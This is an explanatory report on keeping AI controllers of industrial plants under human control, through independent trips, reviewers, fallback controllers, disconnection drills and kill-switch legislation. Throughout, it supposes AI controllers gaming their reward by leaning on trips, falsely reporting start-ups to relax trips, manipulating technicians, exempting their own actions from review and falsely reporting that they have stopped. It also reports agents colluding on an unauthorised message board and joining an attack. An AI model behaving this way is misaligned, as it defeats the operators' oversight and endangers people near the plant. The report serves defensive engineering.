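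Training in AI does not solve the problem either. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. The trial compared flawed advice with sound advice, so it does not show how the doctors would have done without AI.

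These participants were students and doctors. Plant operators may do better with equipment they know well, or worse at the end of a night shift. The percentages cannot serve as a plant's probability of failure on demand (PFD), but they make it hard to assume that a reviewer will catch nearly every bad command. CISA warns that operators may miss safety-critical information if the AI misses it, but gives no figures.

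### How much credit an operator gets

Process engineers usually credit an operator who responds to an alarm with a PFD of 0.1, or one failure in ten. HSE calls 0.1 typical and puts the best achievable figure at 0.01, for sites that take exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. HSE's guidance for inspectors, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, classes any operator response with a claimed PFD below 0.1 as part of a safety instrumented system, so the whole arrangement, including the operator, must meet the standards for automatic trips.

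Bridges and colleagues accept even 0.1 without further calculation only if the operator has at least 15 minutes to detect, diagnose and act, has explicit instructions, can respond without other people, and gets feedback on whether the action worked. Otherwise the company has to calculate the reliability or demonstrate it with site data, for example from timed drills. Supporting a figure of 0.1 takes about 30 successes in a row, as with fault-injection tests.

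The alarm also has to be separate from the control system that caused the problem. Bridges and colleagues give no credit when operators correct their own mistakes. By the same reasoning, an operator who approved a bad command from the AI controller should get no credit for noticing its effects later.

The operator is only one link in this chain. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, points out that the instrument has to work, the alarm has to sound, and the operator has to know what to do and do it correctly. Suppose the instrument fails on 2% of demands, the alarm on 1% and the operator on 10%. The chance that something fails is then

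1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.127

so the operator would have to fail less than about 7% of the time for the whole response to reach 0.1.

These figures apply to a clear alarm with a written response. Judging an open-ended proposal from an AI controller is usually harder, so routine approval should not get even the 0.1 credit until the plant has measured how many bad proposals its reviewers catch.

### When there are too many proposals

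Suppose an AI controller makes 120 proposals an hour and each takes two minutes to check properly. Checking them all takes 240 minutes of work every hour, which requires four reviewers working without a break. A single reviewer would have 30 seconds per proposal. Keeping four posts filled around the clock takes 672 hours a week, or about 19 people working 35 hours each.

Four reviewers would still fall behind because proposals arrive unevenly. With five reviewers and random variation in arrival and checking times, a proposal would wait about a minute on average before anyone opened it.

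Boredom is another difficulty. If one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, each of the four reviewers sees one about every 33 working hours. A reviewer who approved everything without looking would be right 99.9% of the time. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* warns that fatigue weakens monitoring, particularly at night. It describes a staffing assessment in which a team spends about two hours on each emergency scenario, checking whether the people on duty could detect the problem, diagnose it and recover. A plant with an AI controller should include in its assessment a scenario in which many proposals arrive during an emergency.

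The simplest way to give a reviewer enough time for each decision is to ask for approval only when an action is irreversible or outside its normal range. If 5% of 120 actions an hour meet that test, the reviewer gets six and has five minutes for each, with half the hour left to watch the plant. Nobody approves the other 114, so fixed limits outside the AI controller have to constrain them. Small steps can also add up to a dangerous change, so the normal range should cover the total change over an hour or a day as well as each command. Engineers, rather than the AI controller, have to define which actions are irreversible, because the controller could otherwise exempt its own actions from review.

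Two-person approval doubles the labour and adds delay. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of bad proposals. If their misses were independent, both would miss 4%. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from the same misleading screen, at least 10% get through. Having the second person read a separate instrument, without first seeing the colleague's decision, would be a better use of their time than having both study the same page. Two-person approval is a poor fit for emergencies, where a response that needs several people already doesn't qualify for Bridges and colleagues' automatic 0.1 credit.

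A plant can measure how well its reviewers catch faults by mixing faulty proposals written by engineers in with the genuine ones. Adding one for every hundred genuine proposals would mean about 29 a day at this plant, and under an hour of extra checking. If reviewers caught 48 of 60, the catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 88%. The planted faults also give reviewers a reason to stay alert.

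The main danger is that a reviewer approves a planted fault and it reaches the equipment, so something outside the AI controller has to block it every time. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted faults. As with AI checkers, a high catch rate on planted faults may overstate how well reviewers detect the AI controller's own errors, especially if the controller's explanations are persuasive.

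### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. Under the article, they should also stay aware of automation bias. Sharma and Pursiainen add that, under the Act, overseers should have the necessary competence, training and authority.

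The article allows the provider to build the oversight measures into the AI system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. It does not explicitly require these measures to be independent of the AI system, for example through a separate sensor, a separate display or a stop control outside the system. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain remote biometric identification systems, not for infrastructure.

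A dashboard that gets all its data from the AI controller could therefore arguably comply. A regulator could object that this makes the oversight ineffective, because nobody can detect a false reading on a display that repeats it. That interpretation is reasonable, but the text does not settle the question. *ISO/IEC TS 8200* (2024), a technical specification that Sharma and Pursiainen discuss, puts more emphasis on whether people can observe the system and take control in time, but it is voluntary.

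Article 14 does not apply to AI controllers outside the high-risk class, and a controller that only optimises performance may fall outside it. Owners who want a separately wired gauge will usually have to specify it themselves when they buy the system.

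## Automatic trips that the AI controller cannot reach

A trip can protect a plant when a hazard develops too fast for an operator to respond, or when a convincing explanation has misled the operator. Engineers call a complete trip, from sensor to valve or circuit breaker, a safety instrumented function, and each function guards against one hazardous event. For the water tank, the function stops the inflow when the level reaches 95%.

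### The parts of a trip

HSE recommends that the sensor measure the hazard as directly as possible. A gauge that infers the level from pressure, for example, will be wrong if the liquid's density changes. HSE also prefers a transmitter, which reports a continuous value, to a simple switch, and suggests comparing its reading with the control system's. A broken switch can look the same as a working one until the water reaches it, but a transmitter stuck at six metres will soon show a different level from a working gauge. A one-way link can send the trip's readings out for this comparison without giving the AI controller access to the trip.

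A relay is enough for the tank's logic. If the logic is programmable, the AI controller must have no login, network path or shared memory through which it could change the limit or switch the function off.

The final device needs the most attention, because HSE says that actuators are frequently the least reliable part of a trip. HSE also warns against assuming that an ordinary control valve can shut off a flow completely. The trip should therefore have its own shut-off valve in the same pipe as the control valve. Either valve can then stop the water, so the AI controller cannot overrule the trip by opening its own valve. If the trip stops a pump, its signal should act directly on the switch that feeds the motor, without passing through a programmable motor controller. (On power grids, protective relays do a similar job with circuit breakers.)

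Loss of power should lead to the safe state. Electricity or compressed air holds the tank's shut-off valve open against a spring. When the level reaches the limit, the logic cuts the supply and the spring closes the valve. The same thing happens if a cable breaks or the building loses power, so these faults cause a false trip instead of a missed one. The method does not suit every process, because some reactors need cooling water or an injected chemical to become safe. HSE counts the supplies these depend on as part of the protective system.

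After a trip, the valve should stay shut until a person resets the trip. If the tank's trip reset itself when the level fell to 94%, an AI controller with a stuck gauge would keep refilling the tank and tripping again, and each cycle would be another chance for the trip to fail. With a reset switch at the tank, somebody has to go there and find the cause. A reset button on the control screen is weaker protection, because the AI controller may be able to press it.

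### How much time there is

Suppose the tank normally fills at 0.5% of its height a minute. If the trip fails at its 95% limit, there are 10 minutes to stop the water before the tank overflows at 100%. A control-room operator with a separate alarm might just have time to step in, according to guidance from Bridges and colleagues. But if the AI controller can open every inlet at once and fill the tank at 2% a minute, the operator has only 2.5 minutes, which is too short for a person to be an adequate backup.

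The trip has a time budget too, because water keeps flowing while the sensor responds and the valve closes. If R is the fastest possible rise and t is the trip's total response time, the highest safe limit is

limit = 100% − R × t

Suppose t is three minutes, mostly because a large valve closes slowly, and assume full flow until it has closed. At the normal rate, the level rises another 1.5% after the trip and stops at 96.5%. With every inlet open, it rises another 6%, so the tank overflows even though every part of the trip worked as designed. To prevent this, the limit would have to be at most 94%, which leaves no allowance for error.

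The owner could lower the limit, buy a faster valve, or fit a narrower pipe that caps the inflow at 1% a minute. The pipe is attractive because it works whatever the software does. With it, the water would stop rising at 98% even with the original 95% limit.

Engineers therefore have to size a trip for the worst command that the AI controller can send, not just for normal operation. For chemical reactions that can run away, HSE similarly wants proof that the protection can handle the worst mixture and the highest achievable temperature and pressure. For an AI controller, the worst case includes unusual combinations of commands, such as opening all the inlets while closing the outlets. Engineers have to identify these combinations by examining the equipment that the AI controller can reach, because years of sensible commands do not rule them out.

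An AI controller can also weaken the safety case by relying on the trip more often. If its developers rewarded it for storing as much water as possible, it might learn to run the tank just below the limit and rely on the trip when it makes a mistake. HSE's rule of thumb is that the time between tests should be about a tenth of the time between demands on the trip. Yearly tests are enough if the trip is needed once every ten years, but if it is needed every year, it would have to be tested about every five weeks.

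### Two out of three votes

A single sensor can fail by missing a high level or by reporting one that does not exist. Adding sensors reduces one problem but can worsen the other, depending on how many must agree before the trip acts.

Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of having failed when the trip is needed and a 5% chance of falsely reading high at some point in the year. Suppose also that the sensors fail independently and that nobody repairs them before the annual test.

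| Arrangement | Chance of a missed trip | Chance of a false trip in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 1% | 5% |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.25% |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.73% |

Two-out-of-three voting is popular because it improves both figures. If p is the chance that one sensor fails, the chance that at least two of the three fail is 3p² − 2p³. Failures with a shared cause, which the beta factor measures, would considerably raise the smallest figures in the table.

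False trips do harm beyond lost production. Donnelly, Abuhmida and Tubb (2022), in *The drift of industrial control systems to pseudo security*, point out that a plant that keeps shutting down for no reason counts as unreliable, even if it always fails safely. Staff who have experienced several false trips are also more likely to bypass the next one, and an AI controller trying to get the trip disabled would have a plausible argument.

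Voting loses much of its value if the AI controller can write to even one of the three sensors. If that sensor always reports a normal level, the other two must both work for the trip to act. The chance of a missed trip then rises about 67-fold, from 0.03% to 1.99%. The control panel still shows three healthy sensors.

### Buncefield

Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, overflowed even though it had a separate high-level switch. *Buncefield*, the official account by the UK's major accident hazard regulators, the COMAH Competent Authority, describes two devices on the tank. A gauge showed staff the level and triggered three alarms. The switch was set above the alarm levels and should have closed the incoming pipelines automatically.

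Petrol began flowing into the tank at 18:50 on 10 December 2005. At 03:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, so the alarms did not sound, much as in the water tank example. The switch did not work either, and by 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded just after 06:00. Over 40 people were injured, and the fire burned for five days.

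The switch had a lever for routine tests. The lever's lowest position disabled the switch, and only a padlock kept the lever from dropping there. The supplier had not explained this, and the installer's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to deter tampering, so they left it off. A routine test could therefore leave the switch disabled. HSE asks for a check that equipment is back in working order after maintenance, and this check matters as much as the test itself.

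The switch did not depend on the gauge, but the same contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge. The depot did not properly track faults in either. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, and the operations manager did not know how often it was failing. In 2004 the depot had also kept using the tank for about three months after people there knew that its previous switch did not work, so the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) was 1 during that time.

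Software could have exposed the stuck gauge. According to an account from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, the gauging system could raise an alarm when a tank's level did not change as expected, but staff had apparently not set up the alarm correctly for tank 912. The control screen also had a red emergency stop button that nobody had connected, and several supervisors did not know this.

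Other weaknesses would matter more with an AI controller. Everyone in the control room could change the alarm settings, so an AI controller using a staff login could have changed them too, although the regulators found no sign that this access contributed to the accident. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline supplying the tank rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. At the higher rate, the last 5% of a 6,000 cubic metre tank fills in 20 minutes instead of 33. An AI controller that set pumping rates could reduce the time left to respond in the same way.

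### Triton

In the 2017 Triton incident, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia over the plant's network. Somebody had left a physical key switch on the controllers in the programming position. With the key in its normal position, network access alone should not have been enough to change the safety program.

MITRE's *Safety Instrumented Systems* (2019), part of a widely used catalogue of attacks and defences, advises owners to segment all such systems from operational networks. This is more important with an AI controller, which is already a legitimate part of the operational network. The key switch must still be guarded, because an AI controller could ask a technician to leave it in the programming position for an update that never comes. Staff can remove the key and store it elsewhere, and a separately wired alarm can warn them if the switch stays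 in the wrong position.

### One product or two?

Many vendors now sell control and safety as a single product. Diaz and Peixoto, product marketing managers at the automation company Emerson, compare this integrated design with a separate design, in which control and safety are not connected, and an interfaced design, in which they can exchange data. In Emerson's integrated design, control and safety share engineering tools and operator screens, but the safety logic runs on its own hardware. Donnelly and colleagues describe other products that put both functions in one box.

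The vendors argue that simplicity makes plants safer. In *Providing independent layers of protection with integrated safety systems*, a paper from the automation company ABB, Duran and Johnson say that staff have only one system to learn and maintain, and that modern diagnostics can cover more than 99% of faults without duplicate hardware. To keep the functions independent inside the product, they recommend separate development teams, different types of chip and partitioned memory, with certification by an outside body.

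Duran and Johnson support this with HSE figures on why safety systems fail. Changes after commissioning caused 20% of failures, and operation and maintenance caused another 15%, so a system that is easier to maintain could plausibly help. But the largest cause, at 44%, was inadequate specification, which combining the products does not fix.

They also report that the chemical company Dow has successfully used combined systems in hundreds of installations since the mid-1990s. At one European plant, about a quarter of more than 100 safety loops share sensors with the control system. Dow adjusts its testing to allow for the risk of common-cause failure. Its experience shows that integration can work, but the paper gives no accident rates to show whether combined systems are safer than separate ones.

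Diaz and Peixoto add that every link between two separately bought systems needs its own security protection, which staff have to maintain for decades. A fully separate system avoids the link but tends to miss updates, and connecting it for maintenance brings delay and risk each time.

Donnelly and colleagues want strict segregation, with separate power, cabling, sensors and actuators, logic and memory. They argue that partitioned memory is still shared memory, and that software bad enough to need a safety system may interfere with a safety system running beside it. They also cite a 2018 survey of 1,703 designers of embedded systems, in which 43% did not use regular code reviews by colleagues. This finding is a reason to distrust vendors' assurances, but it does not show that integrated products fail more often. Neither Donnelly and colleagues nor the vendors compare accident rates.

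The two camps also disagree about what one clause of IEC 61511 requires. Donnelly and colleagues say the clause makes separation mandatory, but complain that the standard never defines "separation". Duran and Johnson say it requires only as much separation as the safety system needs to keep its integrity. They cite US guidance that physical separation may be unnecessary if neither failures of the control system nor work on it can dangerously affect the safety system.

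An AI controller strengthens the case for segregation. In the design that Diaz and Peixoto favour, the safety system sits inside the control system's defences and can be reached only through the control system's gateway. This may keep outsiders away, but an AI controller running in the control system is already inside those defences.

Duran and Johnson's integrated system can change its trip limits as the plant starts up and shuts down, and it can apply and remove bypasses automatically. They list this as a benefit, and it does solve the problem of staff sometimes forgetting to remove a manual bypass. But it becomes a risk if the AI controller supplies the information about what the plant is doing, because the controller could then relax a trip by wrongly reporting a start-up.

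A new plant with an AI controller should therefore have a separate safety system unless there is a strong reason against it. Donnelly and colleagues go further and recommend non-programmable safety hardware behind AI control, though they admit its cost currently limits it to major projects. An owner who already has an integrated product could keep the AI controller outside it, run the safety logic on dedicated hardware with fixed limits, and use locks that require someone to be physically present for any change. Diaz and Peixoto also recommend such locks.

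### Can AI be part of the trip?

Some companies may want to use AI inside the trip itself, for example to recognise a leak on camera that no simple sensor can detect. Older standards discourage this. IEC 61508 grades safety functions such as trips by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For trips that rarely have to act, SIL 2 means a probability of failure on demand between 0.01 and 0.001. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), the software part of the standard does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI can make a system harder to understand, predict and test.

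The newer technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), takes a more open approach. It is meant to help developers use AI appropriately in safety functions. It contains guidance but no requirements, so it cannot override a standard that forbids AI.

The technical report classifies AI by how far existing safety standards can deal with it. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) explains that developers can use existing methods to build and review class I technology, but only partly for class II and not at all for class III. A small set of rules that engineers can read in full might fall into class I, while a deep neural network probably would not.

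The technical report also defines six usage levels, from A1, where the AI makes automated decisions inside the safety system, to D, where the AI is outside the safety function and segregated well enough to have no effect on it. Level D is the easiest to justify because conventional risk reduction still works, whatever the AI's class.

Flehmig and colleagues designed a level D system for refuelling ships with hydrogen. Their AI forecasts how a leak will spread so that operators can act early, while a conventional emergency shutdown acts on its own if the gas reaches a flammable concentration. A fault in the AI could cause unnecessary action but could not block the shutdown. But the AI and the shutdown read the same hydrogen sensors, so level D protects the trip from the AI without guaranteeing that the two use independent evidence.

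For AI that needs a protective structure around it, the technical report suggests switching to a non-AI backup when a detector finds a problem, limiting the AI to a safe range of outputs, or letting several models vote. Voting looks the weakest because models often make the same errors. The report also warns that a model that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour engineers tested, so a model inside a trip should stay fixed between formal reviews.

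A cautious design would let the AI trigger an extra trip but never delay or cancel the conventional one. The plant would still have its original protection if the AI missed a leak, and detecting a leak that was not there would cause a false trip. The owner should not weaken the conventional trip on the grounds that the AI usually acts first.

The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set actual requirements. DIN, the German standards body, says in *Artificial intelligence*, its page for the first part, that this part will cover AI inside safety functions, non-AI functions that guard AI systems, and AI used to develop and verify safety functions. The comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development in October. Until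 the specification is finished, an owner who wants a learned model inside a trip has to justify it under general safety standards not written for machine learning.

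## Disconnecting the AI controller and running without it

A trip stops the process, but operators who no longer trust their AI controller usually want to stop the AI and keep the process running. Turning the pump off, for example, is safe only until the tank runs out of water. If the tank is 92% full and customers draw 0.5% of its capacity a minute, that takes about three hours.

Disconnecting the AI controller without changing anything else can also be dangerous, because a PLC will often keep following the last command it received. If that command was to run the pump, and the tank was 80% full with the level rising 0.5% a minute, the water would reach the 95% trip level in half an hour with nobody in control. The operator therefore has to block every route by which the AI can act and hand the process to a fallback controller, which may be simpler automation or people working by hand.

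### What has to end

An AI agent consists of a model and software called a harness, which connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* notes that telling an agent to stop does little if it can keep using its tools. According to a New Business article on official guidance, agents can also create sub-agents for particular tasks, so there may be more than one agent to stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) adds that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so no single button turns one off.

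| What must end | Why it can outlast the model | How the operator can end it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model access | The harness may reconnect, or call a different model | Block the route to the model at the plant's own firewall |
| Credentials | A key works for any program that holds it | Revoke it in a login system that the AI controller cannot manage |
| Open sessions | A session that is already logged in may survive a change of password | Close the session from the equipment's end |
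| Queued commands | Schedules and timers in a PLC run without the AI | Clear them, then compare all settings with a trusted list |
| Copies and sub-agents | They may run on other machines with their own logins | Stop everything on a list kept outside the AI, and block unlisted machines |

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC told organisations to make sure they can halt an agent immediately, if necessary by restricting its network access and its communication with the model. It also told them to consider software keys, delegated permissions and logged-in sessions when assessing the damage an agent could do, and to name the people responsible for each agent. It warned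 against relying only on safeguards built into the model. The advice is interim, and formal guidance will replace it. Because it is written for organisations in general, a plant owner also needs a plan for keeping the process running.

The person on shift must be able to disconnect the AI controller without relying on the controller itself or waiting for a manager or vendor. The quickest way is a switch that physically breaks the path between the AI and the equipment. If there is no other path, the switch cuts off the model, its copies and its sub-agents together, and staff can revoke their logins afterwards. Commands that have already reached a PLC are more urgent than the logins, because the switch cannot recall them.

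Staff should confirm at the equipment that an AI agent has stopped, since the agent's own report may be false. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that Congress has not passed, would count it as an incident when an AI system conceals its actions from a shutdown mechanism.

### A simple controller in reserve

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes a way to organise the handover, called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the process in normal conditions while a simple controller stands by. The simple controller performs less well, but engineers can verify it thoroughly. A monitor tracks the process and switches to the simple controller before the process reaches a state from which that controller could not recover it.

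The monitor only has to check whether the simple controller could take over from the present state and keep the process within its limits, not whether the complex controller's commands are sensible. Engineers work out in advance the set of states from which the simple controller could do this, called the recovery region, and the monitor switches to the simple controller before the process leaves that region.

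Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller used new control laws designed for that aircraft. A secondary controller used laws based on the older Boeing 747's. The normal controller could use whatever control was most efficient, as long as it kept the aircraft in conditions where the secondary controller could keep it stable.

Sha also gave a reason to prefer this arrangement to several complex programs that vote. He assumed that a program's failure rate rises with its complexity, C, and falls with the effort spent on it, E, so that over a fixed period

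reliability = e^(−C/E)

Suppose a complex controller has C = 1 and the budget is E = 10. Spending the whole budget on one version gives a reliability of 90.5%. Splitting it among three versions gives 74.1% each, and a majority vote raises this only to 83.3%, even if the versions fail independently, which the student-written versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment did not. If the budget is instead split equally between the complex controller and a simple one with a tenth of the complexity, the simple controller's reliability is 98.0% and the complex controller's falls to 81.9%, but safety no longer depends on the complex controller if the monitor works. The formula is an assumption and the numbers are only illustrative, so the calculation explains Sha's reasoning but doesn't prove that it holds for real software.

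For the tank, the simple controller could turn the pump on at 60% and off at 80%. Its electricity would cost more, because it could not wait for cheap hours as the AI controller does, but an engineer could check every case it will face. Like a trip, the monitor and the simple controller need their own level sensor and must be inaccessible to the AI controller. Sha designed Simplex to handle faulty software, not an attacker or a disobedient AI controller.

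Knowing the recovery region is the harder requirement, though it is easy for one tank with one inlet valve. In a power grid or a chemical reactor, many quantities affect each other, so engineers may have to settle for a cautious estimate, and the AI would then lose control more often than necessary. A mistake in their model of the plant could make both the estimate and the simple controller wrong, which would be a common-cause failure.

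### When to switch

Suppose that the AI controller can open every inlet and fill the tank at 2% a minute, and that the trip acts at 95%. The monitor needs 30 seconds to detect the problem and hand over, and the fallback controller needs 60 seconds to close the control valve. If water flows at the full rate until the valve has closed, the level rises by

2% × 1.5 minutes = 3%

so the monitor has to switch by 92% to stay below the trip. This is the calculation for the trip's own limit, with 95% in place of 100%.

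Any possible error in the reading must also be subtracted from the limit. If the gauge could read 1% too low, the limit falls to 91%. Switching late would be serious because this tank's trip valve is too slow to prevent an overflow when the level rises 2% a minute. The narrower pipe caps the rise at 1% a minute, so the monitor can switch as late as 93.5%.

Engineers should set the monitor, like the trip, for the worst command the AI controller could give, unless something outside the AI prevents it from opening more inlets when the tank is nearly full. At the normal filling rate of 0.5% a minute, the level would rise only 0.75% during the handover, so a monitor that used the current rate could wait until 94.25% and leave the AI controller more room. But the AI controller could fill the tank slowly to 94% and then open every inlet, and the level would be heading for 97% before the fallback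 controller could stop it.

The AI controller can also fail by no longer sending signals. A watchdog timer detects this much sooner than a level limit would. For example, if the AI controller normally sends a signal every ten seconds, the fallback controller could take over after 30 seconds without one. A person should then decide when to return control to the AI controller, as with resetting a trip.

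### Google's data centres

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an early industrial system that combined on-site limits with a way for operators to leave AI control. Google and its AI company DeepMind built it to run the cooling in Google's data centres. Every five minutes, an AI system in the cloud received readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the most efficient ones that met its safety constraints. The local control system checked these instructions against its own limits before carrying them out.

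Operators could exit AI control at any time and return the cooling to the site's existing conventional rules. The system could also switch back automatically. The developers restricted the AI to a narrower range than it could have used, which gave up some savings, but it still cut the energy used for cooling by about 30% on average.

The design resembles Simplex in that a simpler controller was always available and switching to it did not depend on the AI. The case was unusually favourable, though, because Google owned both the AI and the data centres, so nobody had to settle whether the developer or the operator had the authority to disconnect the AI. Gamble and Gao's account concentrates on energy savings. It shows that the arrangement was practical but gives no basis for estimating a probability of failure on demand (PFD).

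### The stand-down drill

An operator can find out whether disconnection works by practising it. Homeland Security Newswire calls this a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer access any system and has stopped acting. The drill has to include agents that work as a team.

In July 2026, during internal cyber-security tests at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says these were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the numbers do not apply to a water works. But a drill that stopped one agent at a time would have revealed little about how to stop the group.

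A plant should hold its first drills on a simulator or test rig. Drills on the live plant should take place during a quiet period, with every trip in service and an experienced operator near the equipment. The supervisor first tells the AI controller to stop and notes whether it does. The supervisor then disconnects it either way, because disconnection counts as a barrier only if it works when the AI fails to stop when told to.

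The most basic measurement is the time to stop, which is the time between the order to disconnect and the last AI command that reaches the equipment. How short it must be depends on the process. If disconnecting the tank's AI controller takes five minutes, the water could rise by 10% during that time. Manual disconnection is then too slow for that hazard, and the plant has to rely on the monitor and the trip.

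Staff should also count the commands that still execute after the cut-off. If the AI controller has scheduled a valve to open at 2 a.m. and the drill ends at 1 a.m., staff could easily miss it. To catch such commands, they have to search the PLC's stored schedules or keep watching until the longest schedule has finished. Copies of an agent could also stay inactive during a drill, so staff should search network records for them as well as wait for them to act.

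The third measurement is how many hours the plant runs stably by hand, with every important quantity in its normal range. The owner should compare this with how long it would take to repair or replace the AI controller. If that would take three days and the longest drill lasted eight hours, the drill provides evidence for only a ninth of the period. An eight-hour drill may also miss the night shift, the morning peak in demand or the next delivery of chemicals. If the fallback is automatic, the owner should time automatic and manual running separately, because a good result for one is little evidence that the other will work.

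Supporting a PFD of 0.1 takes about 30 successful drills in a row, the same number as for an operator's response. A plant that held a drill every month would need two and a half years. A new model, tool or login could invalidate the earlier results, so the plant should repeat the drill after every such change.

### Operators who are out of practice

Operators can run the system manually only if they still know how, and the better the AI controller is, the less practice they get. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She added that operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than in normal operation.

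Some of the best evidence comes from aviation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. A plant operator might similarly remember how to close a valve but be slow to work out which valve to close.

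People may lose skill quickly when they rely on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres began using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22% in the three months after. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the workload.

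Neither study involved plant operators, and neither shows how many hours of practice are enough. But given their results, an owner can't safely assume that staff who ran a plant by hand five years ago could do so today. A dependency inventory should therefore list manual skill as something the AI controller can weaken, even when the controller is working perfectly.

Regular practice takes more time and staff than it first appears. Eight hours of manual running a month takes up about 1% of the plant's time, but if five crews take turns, each crew practises only once every five months. Giving every crew eight hours a month takes about 5.5% of the plant's time. The owner also has to keep enough people on duty, because an AI controller that saves money by replacing operators may leave too few to run the plant without it.

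### Kill switches held by developers

US politicians proposed several AI "kill switches" in 2026 but designed them for the companies that provide AI models. None had become law by late November.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI providers to be able to stop a model, cut off users' access to it and shut it down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a provider to take these steps. Lieu introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917, and the next step is for a committee to consider it.

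Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch in advanced models, but would let the developer decide whether to use it. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September and Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul wanted a committee to study the risks first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) had reported a day earlier that Congress had no timetable for voting on this or two other AI bills.

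On 18 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on AI that gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. The order did not require a kill switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) explains. The experts and officials' report proposes letting the state halt a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. An order to halt a model would take effect before court review, but officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The recommendations are not binding and the state has no such power today, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom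 touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly in January.

A developer can stop the same model everywhere at once, which no plant can do, but the developer's switch is a poor substitute for one at the plant. The developer cannot see the water level and may not know that the tank exists. Stopping the model does not clear the commands waiting in a PLC, and it may not affect a copy running on the plant's own computers. Reaching the developer and explaining the problem also takes time, and the tank's monitor has only 90 seconds.

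Many AI controllers would fall outside the House bill in any case. It covers AI systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing power, from companies that earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. A small model trained to run pumps would fall far below these thresholds.

If a plant's AI controller depends on a covered model, the switch creates a new hazard, because a shutdown order could remove the controller without warning. The House bill would require the provider to tell operators about an order only "to the extent practicable", and it sets no minimum notice. A provider could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying, so it would have a strong reason to comply before its customers were ready. The provider could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and the bill gives the plant no right to ask.

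Under the bill, officials writing the detailed rules would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require measures such as moving dependent operations to a backup system. But they would not have to include any of these measures. California's "least restrictive" rule might allow officials to leave a water company's account active, provided they knew the company relied on the model.

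A shutdown could also affect many plants at once. If 40 water companies used the same model, one order to shut it down would switch all 40 to their fallback controllers. A company that had planned to bring in a contractor's engineers might not get them if the other 39 had called the same firm.

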